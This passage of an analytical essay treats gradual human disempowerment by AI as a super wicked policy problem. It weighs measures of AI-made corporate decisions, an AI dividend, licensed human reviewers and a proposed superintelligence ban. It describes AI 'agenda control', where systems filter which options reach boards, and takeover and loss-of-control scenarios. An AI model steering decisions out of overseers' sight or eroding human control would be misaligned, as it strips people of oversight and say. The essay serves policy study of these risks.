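Culture has few such procedures. Researchers can count the songs that AI wrote, but it is much harder to tell whether listeners' tastes are still their own. Governments that tame the measurable parts first may therefore neglect culture, even if it matters as much.

The weakest of the three premises is that gains add up. Suppose, for illustration, that people's overall influence is their influence over the economy multiplied by their influence over the state, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If both start at 0.5, overall influence is 0.25. A programme then meets its target by raising influence over the economy to 0.8, which would bring overall influence to 0.40. But if companies respond by lobbying harder and influence over the state falls to 0.3, overall influence is 0.24, slightly lower than before the programme.

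Interaction between systems can also help. Workers with more bargaining power can pay for campaigns that defend the courts, which can then protect the workers. If both numbers rose to 0.8, the total would be 0.64, a larger gain than the sum of the gains from raising each number alone. So interaction doesn't rule out taming, but it is a reason to start with parts whose gains support other parts and to keep watching the parts nobody is working on.

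### A worked example: who decides in large companies

The claim that human influence over firms is declining is too vague to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Available figures are related but don't measure this share. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 60% of executives said they regularly use AI to support their decisions, but that would include an executive who asks a chatbot to summarise a report. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. These are useful for following trends but don't show when a regulator should act.

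A more precise question would be what share of major decisions AI made last year at a country's 500 largest companies. To answer it, a regulator would need a unit, a data source and a threshold.

The unit could be one decision that a company's rules reserve for its board or most senior executives, such as buying another company, closing a factory or appointing the head of a division. Since companies could reserve fewer decisions, the regulator would add every commitment above 1% of annual revenue and every dismissal of more than 100 people. A decision would count as made by AI if the company adopted an AI system's recommendation unchanged and nobody with the power to reject it had seriously examined an alternative.

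The regulator needs evidence that people review AI recommendations seriously. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research with Moon, Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. The regulator could require a record of who reviewed each recommendation, for how long, and which alternatives they considered.

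Suppose a company makes 40 major decisions in a year. An AI system recommends an option in 30 of them, and the board adopts 27 of these recommendations unchanged. Auditors find a real review in 15 of those 27 cases, so AI made the other 12 decisions, or 30% of the total. A survey of AI support would have given a figure of 75%. The board overrode only three of the 30 recommendations, but that could mean either that the board was careless or that it was careful and the AI gave good advice.

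The data could come from board papers, minutes and the AI systems' logs. Companies would file a yearly return, and outside auditors would check a random sample of decisions against these records and interview the people involved. The regulator would publish averages by industry, weighted by revenue so that larger companies counted for more.

Because the point of no return is unknown, the threshold should trigger a cheap precaution. For example, if AI made more than 10% of major decisions in an industry for two years in a row, every company there would have to show that its staff could run the business for a month without it. Moon and Boudreaux likewise recommend testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making, and considering minimum levels of human participation in areas such as critical infrastructure. An electricity company might therefore face a stricter rule at 25%,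 under which people would have to review and approve every major decision. Both numbers are arbitrary, but they are low because training replacements can take years. The regulator could revise them after the first few returns.

### What the measure leaves out, and how companies could game it

A board can make every final choice and still have little influence over the result. This can happen through what Moon and Boudreaux call "AI agenda control", in which AI systems shape which options reach decision-makers. If a system screens 200 possible acquisitions and shows the board three, the directors may debate them for two days and choose one. The regulator would record a human decision, although the system rejected 197 companies that the directors never considered.

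The count would also miss market pressure. Directors who fear for the share price, as in the 80,000 Hours scenario, may review every recommendation carefully and still feel unable to refuse one.

A count of major decisions also leaves out the small ones. Boudreaux warns that millions of individually reasonable delegations can together leave no human really deciding anything. Software that sets prices, screens job applicants and schedules shifts might affect workers more than a yearly merger. If new companies run mostly by AI grew quickly outside the top 500, the average could stay flat while people's share of business decisions fell. The measure also would not show whether a few people were gaining power at everyone else's expense, since a chief executive who ignored both staff and AI would get a perfect score.

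Companies could game it by splitting a large purchase into pieces below the 1% limit, renaming a recommendation "analysis", or moving a decision to a consultancy whose own AI did the work. Managers could leave a document open for an hour to create a record of review, or reject a few trivial recommendations to raise the override rate. These are cases of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people try to meet it. Douglas lists how to avoid this problem among the open questions about indicators.

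Auditors could make gaming harder by adding related purchases together and questioning directors without notice. They could also test the quality of the review directly by giving reviewers practice cases that contain a serious error and counting how many catch it. None of this would be foolproof. Douglas expects "red tape" of this sort to be basically doomed in the long term but crucial in the short term, which seems about right for the corporate measure. It could give a government several years of warning, provided the government still wanted to be warned, and Douglas notes that governments may come to have their own reasons to reduce human influence.

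### Parts of the problem that researchers have proposed

Besides the search for more indicators, Douglas suggests several kinds of research. One would study how power shifted in the past, in cases such as the Meiji Restoration in Japan, the East India Company's rule in India and the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. Another would examine when property rights and currency have broken down, rather than take them for granted. Researchers could also run simulations with hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them and whether the agents can escape bad but stable arrangements. The historical cases have the same limit as the oil states, because in both, rulers still needed other people's labour.

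Douglas also wants tests that reward AI systems for working well with people, so that developers have a target other than replacement. The aim is to extend the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone, because that may be an especially useful time to act. Greenblatt doubts that this would work, because better tools for people also attract investment to AI in general, which could bring full automation sooner and leave the period no longer than before. The two disagree about the size of these opposing effects, and so far neither has offered an estimate.

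Greenblatt prefers narrower interventions. Besides the rule on retraining and the personal AI representatives, Greenblatt recommends raising public awareness through transparency, demonstrations of what AI can do, and more frequent releases of new models, so that people negotiate while they still have power. Frequent releases would also narrow the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI that everyone else has. A regulator could measure that gap in months. But shortening it might conflict with safety, since a company may be holding a model back to test it.

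The narrower proposals still depend on the rest of society. For the retraining rule to work, companies might have to give their models to secure third parties, and someone would have to block uses such as designing biological weapons. One commenter objected that access to retraining would not change the AI companies' profits or their head start with more advanced models, but another replied that competition among retrained versions could lower prices.

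The representatives face a problem of timing. A commenter argued that as long as skill in using AI matters, corporate lawyers and officials will get more out of it than ordinary people, who may already have lost their power by the time skill stops mattering. A government might also insist that every representative put the law first, then rewrite the law. A third commenter pointed out that powerful groups compete with one another, so some would have reasons to defend the scheme. That is plausible in a country with strong opposition parties, but it means the representatives would work best where people already had political influence.

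*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the problem into a chain of causes and effects. In its pathway for gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. General capabilities are mostly what people want from AI, so instead of trying to remove the hazard at its source, as engineers often do, Chin places most of the work later in the chain, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their basic needs.

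This shows a finance ministry and a welfare agency where to start, but taming the problem also leaves parts of it out. Chin classifies the risk as non-linear, meaning that feedback and interactions can produce disproportionate effects, yet the pathway follows one scenario about jobs and income. If the welfare agency succeeded completely, people could have enough to live on and still have no say. Chin's comparison with the "flash crash" of May 2010 is also a useful warning about timing. Traders had taken years to hand over so much of the market to algorithms, but automated trading then helped erase almost $1 trillion in market value before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour.

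### Taming too early

Rittel and Webber objected to taming a wicked problem too early because the definition that makes it manageable also determines which remedies people will consider. Roberts gives an example from Tacoma, Washington, where analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated how many deaths arsenic from an industrial plant would cause. Residents pointed out that the agency's model was wrong about the local terrain. The model also left out the jobs that would be lost if the plant closed, which mattered greatly to the town but fell outside the agency's mandate.

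An early definition can also create false confidence. Daviter quotes the philosopher C. West Churchman, who warned in 1967 that a tamed problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". If the corporate measure stayed below 10% for five years, ministers might conclude that people were still in charge of the economy, even though AI systems might by then be choosing nearly every option that reached a board.

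Liu and Maas's *'Solving for X?'* (2021) makes a related argument about AI policy as a whole. They accept that solving defined problems may be necessary, but say governments also need to look for problems nobody has defined yet. Of the four levels of work they distinguish, two involve solving problems, through business as usual and "governance puzzle-solving". The other two involve finding problems, by looking for ways AI could disrupt governance itself and for the long-run paths a society might follow.

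For companies, business as usual might mean enforcing directors' existing duties when they use AI. Puzzle-solving could produce the disclosure rule described above. Somebody looking for disruptions would ask whether company law still works if directors can't understand the decisions they are legally responsible for. The broadest question is what part people should play in an economy that could run without them. A regulator who worked only on the disclosure rule would probably never reach the last two questions.

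Researchers can always find another problem, so waiting for them to finish would mean never passing the disclosure rule. A regulator could instead adopt the rule now, set its definition of an AI-made decision to expire after three years, and pay people outside the agency to look for what the definition leaves out. That would keep most of the speed of taming while making it harder for the first definition to become permanent by habit.

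### When coping is a choice and when it is drift

Some parts of gradual disempowerment will resist even a temporary definition, and coping may be the best strategy for them. Daviter's review suggests when coping makes sense. It cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who judged a policy more by how quickly and easily people could detect and correct its errors than by whether it met its original goal. Another scholar in the review is stricter and considers coping reasonable only when the options are fairly well understood, mistakes do limited harm and somebody can monitor the results. Others doubt that wicked problems ever meet these conditions, because it may be too hard to see how the results differed from what officials expected.

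Their doubt applies strongly to a worldwide loss of human influence, and much less to a school that tries an AI tutor for a term. Coping is a reasoned choice when officials can explain why no single definition will do, can expect to notice a mistake while it is still reversible, and have given somebody the duty and the power to correct it. If any of these is missing, the officials are drifting, even if they call their approach flexible.

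The two can look the same from the outside at first. For example, two education ministries might both let schools use AI as they like. The first keeps enough trained teachers to take back every class, records which decisions about pupils the schools have handed over, and has said it will step in if teachers can no longer explain the grades they sign. The second has no records and no plan to step in, and it lets teacher training shrink because fewer schools are asking for new staff. Their classrooms might be indistinguishable after a year, but after ten years only the first ministry could still reverse its policy.

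## Super wicked problems and policies designed to be hard to reverse

Coping works only while people can still notice a mistake and correct it. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, asked what governments should do when that chance is disappearing. They thought Rittel and Webber's properties fitted most policy problems, so they proposed a narrower class, super wicked problems, with climate change as the standard example. They advised governments to start policies that later governments will find hard to undo, rather than keep every option open as the advice to cope suggests.

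### The four features

A super wicked problem has four features:

1. Time is running out.
2. The people trying to end the problem also cause it.
3. The central authority needed to deal with it is weak or absent.
4. Policy discounts the future irrationally.

Gruetzemacher (2018) applied the concept of super wicked problems to AI before the idea of gradual disempowerment was introduced. In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, he found all four features in the development of AGI, in job automation and in the military use of AI. He classed lesser problems, such as making algorithms accountable, as wicked but not super wicked. Some of his evidence for urgency now looks weak. He cited a survey in which most experts expected AGI within 100 years, which now seems a very long timeline, and a study that put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation within two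 decades. Job losses on anything like that scale have not appeared so far.

Gruetzemacher's point that AI's problems are entangled has held up better. Mass unemployment could bring politicians to power who then abandon agreements on AI safety, so failing to deal with job losses could undermine efforts on the other problems too. Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar argument about the economy and the state.

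Time may be running out to prevent gradual disempowerment, as it is for climate change, but for a different reason. In ordinary politics the losing side can regroup. American supporters of universal health care failed in 1993 and had more success under President Obama. Climate campaigners can't rely on a second chance, because the atmosphere responds to emissions whatever compromise politicians reach. No physical process sets a deadline for disempowerment. People could in principle stop delegating to AI at any time, but they may lose the power to do so. Nobody has a reliable date for when that would happen, whereas climate scientists could at least estimate when emissions had to peak.

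The second feature fits gradual disempowerment very well. Everyone who campaigns against climate change also emits carbon, and Levin and colleagues note that homes and passenger vehicles produced more than a third of American carbon dioxide emissions. Similarly, a union that opposes automation may use AI to draft its legal papers. It may have little choice, since refusing would probably weaken its bargaining position against an employer that uses AI. A climate campaigner who stops flying, by contrast, loses some convenience but keeps about the same political influence.

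Central authority exists for only some parts of the problem. A parliament can decide on its own whether human judges sentence people in its country, but it can't decide how fast foreign companies replace their staff with AI, and those companies may compete with domestic ones.

Irrational discounting is the hardest feature to establish for disempowerment. Levin and colleagues call climate policy irrational because almost no country has matched its policies to what scientists have found. There is no comparable body of findings on disempowerment, so a minister who gives the risk little weight may be unconvinced rather than irrational.

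### Policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a possible reason to expect discounting anyway. Policy myopia is the habit of putting visible crises ahead of slow structural risks. Sahoo argues that AI systems built to hold people's attention will amplify whatever is most alarming at the time. In this account, governments will spend their money and best analysts on it, and the offices that work on prevention will lose their experts. Governments will then delegate more to AI, and the remaining experts will get less practice.

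Sahoo puts this into a simple model. Let C be an institution's capacity to question and change what an AI system recommends, and D the share of decisions it delegates, from 0 to 1. Each year,

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09),

where the 0.09 applies only if people leave their own judgement unused. An agency that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and after 15 years it would have about 6% left. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after about 18 years. Standard safeguards, such as registers where people can contest AI decisions, extend this to about 25 years. Protected budgets for prevention extend it to about 38.

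These numbers are weak evidence. Sahoo borrowed the rates of decline from studies of outsourcing, privatised prisons and the loss of individual skills, and changing them within a plausible range puts the point of no return anywhere from 8 to 50 years away. Sahoo considers it informative that capacity runs out under every assumption tested, but the decline is partly built into the equation, which has no term for hiring or training and so can only reduce capacity.

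As a historical check, Sahoo also reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. That looks like myopia, though the figures depend on how Sahoo sorted the budget and have nothing to do with AI. Sahoo also describes the decline as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since $150 billion was about a twentieth of the total in 2007. The paper gives a believable account of how governments might neglect disempowerment, but it can't be used to estimate how long they have to act.

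### Applied forward reasoning

Levin and colleagues compare a government that discounts the future to a smoker who knows the risks and smokes anyway. Someone trying to quit may pay a friend on Monday to hide Thursday's cigarettes, because they know they won't be able to resist the craving on Thursday. Levin and colleagues want governments to "constrain our future selves" in a similar way. Sahoo's protected budgets, which legislators could change only by a supermajority, are an example.

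The method they propose is applied forward reasoning. Conventional policy analysis estimates the costs and benefits of several options and picks the best. Applied forward reasoning starts with one possible policy and follows it through time. Whom would it affect first? How would it change what they want, and who might join them? Could all this happen before time runs out? Three questions organise the work:

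1. What would make the policy hard to reverse straight away?
2. What would make support grow among the people it already covers?
3. What would extend it to more people?

Only growing support and wider coverage are prerequisites. Immediate stickiness is useful because it gives a policy more time, but a law that is hard to repeal will probably still fall eventually if it gains new opponents every year. A fragile law can survive if it quickly gains supporters. Without wider coverage, even a popular policy stays too small for a problem that no central authority controls.

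The two prerequisites can also conflict. Levin and colleagues suggest that older Americans with public health cover may have resisted extending it to everyone because they feared losing some of their own benefits. If a policy gives its first supporters a reason to keep others out, it keeps their support but cannot expand to more people.

Research on path dependence, the way early choices limit later ones, describes four processes that can make a choice hard to reverse, and the QWERTY keyboard illustrates each of them. A manufacturer that had paid for a QWERTY factory couldn't cheaply switch to another layout, which is *lock-in*. The process was also *self-reinforcing*, meaning that reversal became harder over time, because typists had more to lose from a change as their skills grew. Makers of QWERTY machines earned more from them as the market expanded, an example of *increasing returns*,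 where the benefits of staying with a choice rise. *Positive feedback* occurs when newcomers strengthen the original group's reasons to stay, as a new employer buying QWERTY machines would for people who could already type on them. The layout outlasted the Dvorak keyboard, which was supposed to be more efficient, though economists have disputed how much better it was.

American health care shows the same processes in politics. In the 1930s the government exempted prepaid hospital plans, which became Blue Cross, from tax. The decision was minor, but reversing it would have taken away a popular benefit. Hospitals, doctors and employers then learned to run a private system, and colleges trained accountants to work in it. Workers without insurance saw others getting it and asked for it too. Membership of Blue Cross plans rose from 600,000 in 1937 to about 6 million in 1940 and more than 15 million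 in 1945. Eventually even legislators' idea of what was normal changed, and many conservatives came to prefer private insurance even when it needed public money.

Nobody planned this, and it made universal health care much harder to achieve. Levin and colleagues use it as evidence that small policies can have very large effects, and they hope people can produce such effects on purpose. An unplanned example is weaker evidence for that than a deliberate one would be.

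They call this pattern of small changes that build on one another *progressive incrementalism*. It differs from Lindblom's muddling through because officials choose the early steps for what they will make possible later. It also differs from a large reform that the next government repeals, which they call "faux paradigmatic" because it only looks like a transformation. Some large reforms do last, but observers may credit a single dramatic vote for a change that many smaller decisions prepared over decades.

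### An AI dividend, question by question

A country could tax AI revenue and pay every resident an equal dividend. Suppose AI companies earn $200 billion a year from customers in a country of 50 million people. A 5% tax on that revenue would raise $10 billion, or $200 per resident each year. If the revenue grew tenfold, the yearly dividend would rise to $2,000.

To make the policy hard to reverse, the government could pay the first dividend within months and require a supermajority to reduce it. It could also give other public bodies a stake. When British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008, it cut income taxes at the same time and shared some of the revenue with municipalities and school boards that had committed to becoming carbon neutral. Levin and colleagues approved because those bodies would lose money if the tax disappeared. The tax on consumers lasted nearly 17 years, which is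 fairly long for an unpopular tax, but British Columbia scrapped it in April 2025.

Support for the AI dividend should grow because the payment grows. People would also start to rely on it for rent or school fees, so a cut would hurt more each year. But the companies' tax bills would grow just as fast, and so would the amount of money a finance minister could use for something else.

Widening coverage is harder, because the dividend already reaches everyone in the country and can only expand to other countries. Taxing sales to local customers would help, because a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its offices. Companies that already paid the tax might want other countries to adopt it so that their foreign rivals paid too. Levin and colleagues describe similar alliances, where businesses and campaigners seek the same regulation for different reasons. But a government that wanted to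 attract AI companies could promise not to tax them, and residents who already received a dividend would have little reason to lobby for one in another country.

### How durable Alaska's oil dividend has been

Alaska has come closest to running this experiment. A constitutional amendment in 1976 created the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend that is the same for each person. For more than three decades, a formula in state law set the amount automatically.

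In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. The legislature did not override the veto, and one serving and two former legislators sued (Justia's summary of *Wielechowski v. Alaska*). Residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,000 (The Nome Nugget, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds reduction of PFD*). The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the fund's income was "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes" (quoted in Juneau Empire, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*). Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary to make sure there would be dividends in future.

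Politicians have kept the dividend well below the formula since. According to the governor's office in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), nearly 600,000 Alaskans began receiving $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs in October 2026, an amount the legislature chose. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, calculates that the formula, which is still law, would have paid about $3,900. Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, calls them a tax that costs 80% of Alaskan families more than the alternatives would. Whatever the exact percentage, an equal cut for everybody takes a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's.

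The dividend has therefore survived for 44 years, but it has shrunk. Public support has stopped politicians from abolishing it but not from taking most of it, probably because the government came to need the same money. In its latest year the fund sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of Alaska's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Payments of $1,200 to 600,000 people come to about $720 million, less than a fifth of what the fund sent the state. No other American state has copied the scheme.

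An AI dividend would probably face the same rivalry. If wages and the taxes on them shrank, a government would look for other revenue, and the largest source would be the fund that paid citizens their dividend.

### Shifting the burden to the state

Kulveit and colleagues' deeper objection is that redistribution shifts the burden onto a state that is itself coming to need its citizens less. Redistribution can also give the government the leverage that citizens used to have. People who could once threaten to withhold taxes come to depend on payments that the government can threaten to withhold, for example by delaying them in a city where people are protesting.

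Alaska is a mild case of this. Its government draws most of its unrestricted revenue from investments, but Alaskans still vote, the state still needs people to staff its offices, and federal law limits what it can do. Opponents of the veto could also take the governor to court, although they lost. A national government that had automated its offices and police would face fewer limits.

The design of the dividend could reduce the problem. An independent trust could receive the AI tax and pay all of it to residents, and the government would then have to tax residents to fund itself. If the trust paid out $100 billion and the government wanted $40 billion for schools, legislators would have to vote to take it from people who had already received it. This would force the government to keep asking residents for their consent. It would also avoid what happened in Alaska, where the legislature decides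 how much of the fund's income residents receive.

This would work better against a government tempted to change the trust's rules than against one determined to change them. A government that no longer needed human soldiers, police or officials could change the rules, and it is unclear who would stop it.

### One decisive law

Levin and colleagues are sceptical that a single sweeping law would work better than an incremental policy, even though incremental policies can erode like this. They argue that "big bang" policies, which require everyone to change at once, usually fail to win enough support, and that the few that pass can cause such a shock that people don't comply.

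A current example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban would cover "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people or modify the system's own functions.

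The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Reason magazine, Casar in November named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

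If the act passed, it would do well on immediate stickiness, because the American separation of powers makes laws hard to repeal as well as hard to enact. It would do less well at growing support, because the costs would fall at once on a few rich companies, while the benefit, an averted catastrophe, would be invisible and bring nobody any income. It might still gain some defenders, since employees of several AI companies have endorsed it and officials in the new department would have an interest in keeping the department. To widen coverage, the bill would have the department pursue international agreements. Roll Call reports that some people in the industry object to a compulsory American pause before such an agreement exists.

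Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their case against one-shot policy is limited because small steps have to add up before time runs out. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years has little use for a dividend that needs ten years to gain supporters, and may reasonably prefer a bill with a small chance of passing.

The bill is less well suited to gradual disempowerment because, like a law limited to AGI, it would miss decisions handed to much simpler systems. A long pause would slow AI's improvement and so reduce the pressure to delegate, but companies could keep adopting existing AI. Casar's narrower ban has the same gap. It could lead to broader restrictions if it created groups that wanted them, such as inspectors or companies that had already complied, but if nobody benefits from the ban, its narrowness won't make it harder to repeal.

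### When the diagnosis is wrong

Making a policy hard to reverse is a good idea only if the policy is right. Levin and colleagues were writing about climate change, whose cause scientists had largely settled. People still disagree about whether gradual disempowerment would leave a small elite in power or take power from everyone.

A dividend suits the first possibility better, because it moves money from the owners of AI to everyone else. If everyone is losing control, a dividend helps much less, and it could make the real remedy harder to adopt. Once the dividend had reached $2,000, a law that slowed delegation and cut AI revenue by a quarter would cost every resident $500 a year. The people the government had recruited to defend the dividend would then have a reason to vote against that law. Paying the dividend out of all company profits would weaken this effect, but less so as AI companies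 earned a larger share of those profits.

Levin and colleagues describe early Californian subsidies for wind power that paid for cheap, badly performing turbines and helped spread the belief that alternative energy was unreliable. They also concede that most path-dependent processes begin by accident and are just as likely to worsen a super wicked problem as to ease it. Gruetzemacher similarly warns that an early mistake in AI policy could be hard to reverse from the start.

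It may help to make some parts of a policy harder to change than others. Levin and colleagues distinguish between a policy's broad goals, its instruments and the technical settings of those instruments, which officials can usually adjust most easily. A constitution could give every resident a right to a share of the income from AI, while legislators used ordinary law to set the tax rate and choose which companies paid. The country could then fix mistakes about the details, but this wouldn't help if a share of the income turned out to be the wrong thing to guarantee.

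### When supporters lose their leverage

Applied forward reasoning also assumes that a policy's supporters become stronger as their numbers grow. This was true in the health care example because the government and the economy needed the doctors, employers and insured workers who defended private insurance. AI could make it false by reducing how much supporters are needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers have an alternative to union members, and they think states with advanced surveillance may be able to stop protests before they have any effect. If a policy's supporters doubled in number but each had only a third of their former leverage, their combined strength would fall by a third.

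This changes the order of importance that Levin and colleagues gave to their questions. They could treat immediate stickiness as optional because they expected later support to be the main thing keeping a policy in place. If supporters are at their strongest now, a government has more reason to put protections into a constitution or a treaty early, even though doing so makes a wrong diagnosis more harmful. No design fully satisfies both objections, because one favors protections that are hard to reverse and the other favors protections that are easy to correct. Legal protection also depends on people, since somebody has to enforce a court's ruling against a government that would rather ignore it.

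Another response is to choose policies that keep their supporters necessary. Levin and colleagues suggest training people to install solar panels, partly because the installers would then campaign for more solar power. A comparable policy for AI would train and license people to review AI decisions in hospitals, courts and electricity companies, and to take over when the systems fail. This could be paid for by the taxes on AI that Kulveit and colleagues propose using to subsidise human participation in key sectors. The reviewers would have an interest in defending the law that employed them, and unlike people who only receive a dividend, they could withhold work that the institutions needed.

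Licensed professions have long protected their positions, sometimes in ways that harmed the public, and these reviewers might do the same. Employers would also call them red tape, and that complaint would become more justified each year if the systems kept improving. The reviewers' best defence would be a record of errors that they had caught and the AI had missed. A government that wanted the reviewers to last would have to start collecting that record while there were still plenty of errors to catch.

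## Small-step policy when AI-driven change may be fast and irreversible

Guaranteed dividends and licensed reviewers would bind future governments. The political economist Charles Lindblom gave almost the opposite advice in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials should change policy a little at a time and expect to change it again, because nobody understands society well enough to get a large reform right the first time. Pal, in *Assessing incrementalism*, calls the article one of the most cited works in social science. Lindblom's advice seems to suit gradual disempowerment, since people still disagree about what the problem is, but small steps are safe only if officials can find and correct their mistakes in time.

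### Why Lindblom preferred small steps

Lindblom compared two ways of making policy. Under the root method, an official ranks all the goals, lists every policy that might serve them, predicts the results and picks the best. To control inflation this way, the official would have to decide how many jobs stable prices are worth before looking at any policy. Under the branch method, or muddling through, the official compares a few policies that differ slightly from the current one. If one would lower inflation a little more and the other would save 20,000 jobs, the official only has to choose between those two results.

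People don't have to share a goal either. According to *Policy Adoption*, a textbook chapter on how governments reach decisions, incrementalists, who favour small steps, consider a decision good if the people analysing it can agree on it, even when they disagree about what it is for. A union might support human review of benefit refusals because it saves jobs, while a disability charity supports it because it catches errors.

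Lindblom gave four reasons to expect fewer lasting mistakes from small steps (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all*, 2020). Officials have already seen what similar steps did. They don't have to predict far ahead, because they never expect a policy to settle the problem. Each new step lets them test their earlier predictions. When something goes wrong, they can often repair it fairly quickly.

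In what Lindblom called partisan mutual adjustment, ministries, companies, unions and campaigners each defend their own concerns and respond to one another, so no single official has to consider everybody's interests. He thought every important interest had a watchdog. *Assessing incrementalism* quotes him as saying that this process can often secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any attempt to think of everything at once.

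Lindblom considered this more intelligent than comprehensive planning because a comprehensive plan is impossible. Every planner leaves something out, and a planner who believes the plan is complete is less likely to look for what is missing. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that this criticism of the conventional method has held up well. Acquisition Talk, a blog about American military procurement, gives an example of the habit Lindblom disliked. Once a weapons programme enters full-scale development, the Pentagon expects fixed requirements and a cost estimate for the weapon's whole life. Leaders avoid reopening these questions because doing so makes them look incompetent, so the programme can survive even if nobody would have approved it knowing how it would turn out.

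In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom answered critics who thought small steps were too slow by arguing that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a large reform that passes once in a generation. American Social Security is a fair example. *Policy Adoption* notes that countless small decisions have made it a vastly different programme from the one Congress authorised in 1935. Lindblom also conceded that mutual adjustment is unequal, because business has more influence than other groups, and that some of the largest questions never reach the agenda.

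The Social Security example also shows how small steps could cause gradual disempowerment. A company or ministry that adopts AI usually muddles through too. It compares its present office with a slightly more automated one, chooses the cheaper option, watches what its rivals do and repeats the comparison. If unions and voters lost influence as these steps accumulated, some of Lindblom's watchdogs would lose the means to object.

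### Dror's three conditions

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied to Lindblom in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). Dror thought small steps made sense only if present policies gave tolerable results and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changed much. Otherwise, officials would be adjusting a policy they ought to replace. He also worried that Lindblom's theory would give cautious officials a scientific excuse for inertia.

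Dror asked whether the results of present policies satisfied policymakers and the groups they depend on. As far as AI is concerned, those results are tolerable in most rich countries, where employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. But gradual disempowerment would change which groups policymakers depend on. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies could be satisfied with its policies while most citizens were not. Its officials would then see no reason to make more than small adjustments.

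The problem itself is less likely to stay the same from one step to the next. Suppose a country requires a person to approve every loan refusal that an AI system recommends. The rule may work well when a bank makes 200 refusals a day. If AI agents later negotiate thousands of loans an hour with other firms' agents, regulators can't learn much from how reviewers handled 200 refusals a day. Other parts of the problem are likely to change more slowly. A judge sentencing people in 2030 will probably face much the same questions as a judge today, so a court could test AI advice in small steps for longer than a bank could.

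As the available means change, governments may lose old ones, such as experienced staff and taxes on wages, and gain new ones, such as AI systems that check other AI systems. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that manual oversight may be ineffective for a system that operates across very many institutions, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. They may be right about the scale, but automated oversight also delegates work to AI, so a regulator who adopted it to control delegation would increase the amount of delegation.

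AI therefore meets Dror's conditions best in slow, local institutions and worst in fast markets. Lindblom's answer about speed helps a little, because a regulator could revise the loan rule every three months instead of every five years. That would work only if three months were long enough to learn from each revision.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A regulator who waits for better evidence faces a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could have designed a sensible policy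 on suburbs or smog from that evidence, and once people lived in the suburbs they needed cars.

Kolt and colleagues find the same difficulty in AI and conclude that the case for strong intervention can get weaker as evidence accumulates, because the intervention may no longer work. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before anyone knows how dangerous the disease is. The comparison is useful, but it somewhat understates how hard early action on AI could be to undo. A government can reopen a border after a month, whereas some early rules on AI could create companies and professions that fight to keep them.

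Collingridge recommended favoring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. His advice is much closer to Lindblom's approach than to progressive incrementalism, whose early steps are meant to last.

How strongly the dilemma applies to AI depends on what people build around it. A law firm can cancel a subscription to an AI system within a month, and may be able to switch to a rival's, but replacing the junior lawyers it had stopped training would take far longer. A government that wanted to keep its choices open would therefore get more from protecting the training of junior lawyers than from regulating AI subscriptions, and it could do so without predicting exactly how the technology will develop.

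### Automating a benefits agency

Rittel and Webber object to small steps for a different reason, which is that improving one part of a system can make the whole harder to change. They give this warning under their eighth property, that every wicked problem can be a symptom of another. In their example, an office computerises an administrative process. This cuts costs and makes the work easier, but it also makes the office harder to reorganise, because a system that works smoothly reinforces the existing arrangement and raises the cost of changing it. The people who control the information also gain power, which they may use to resist later changes to their own roles.

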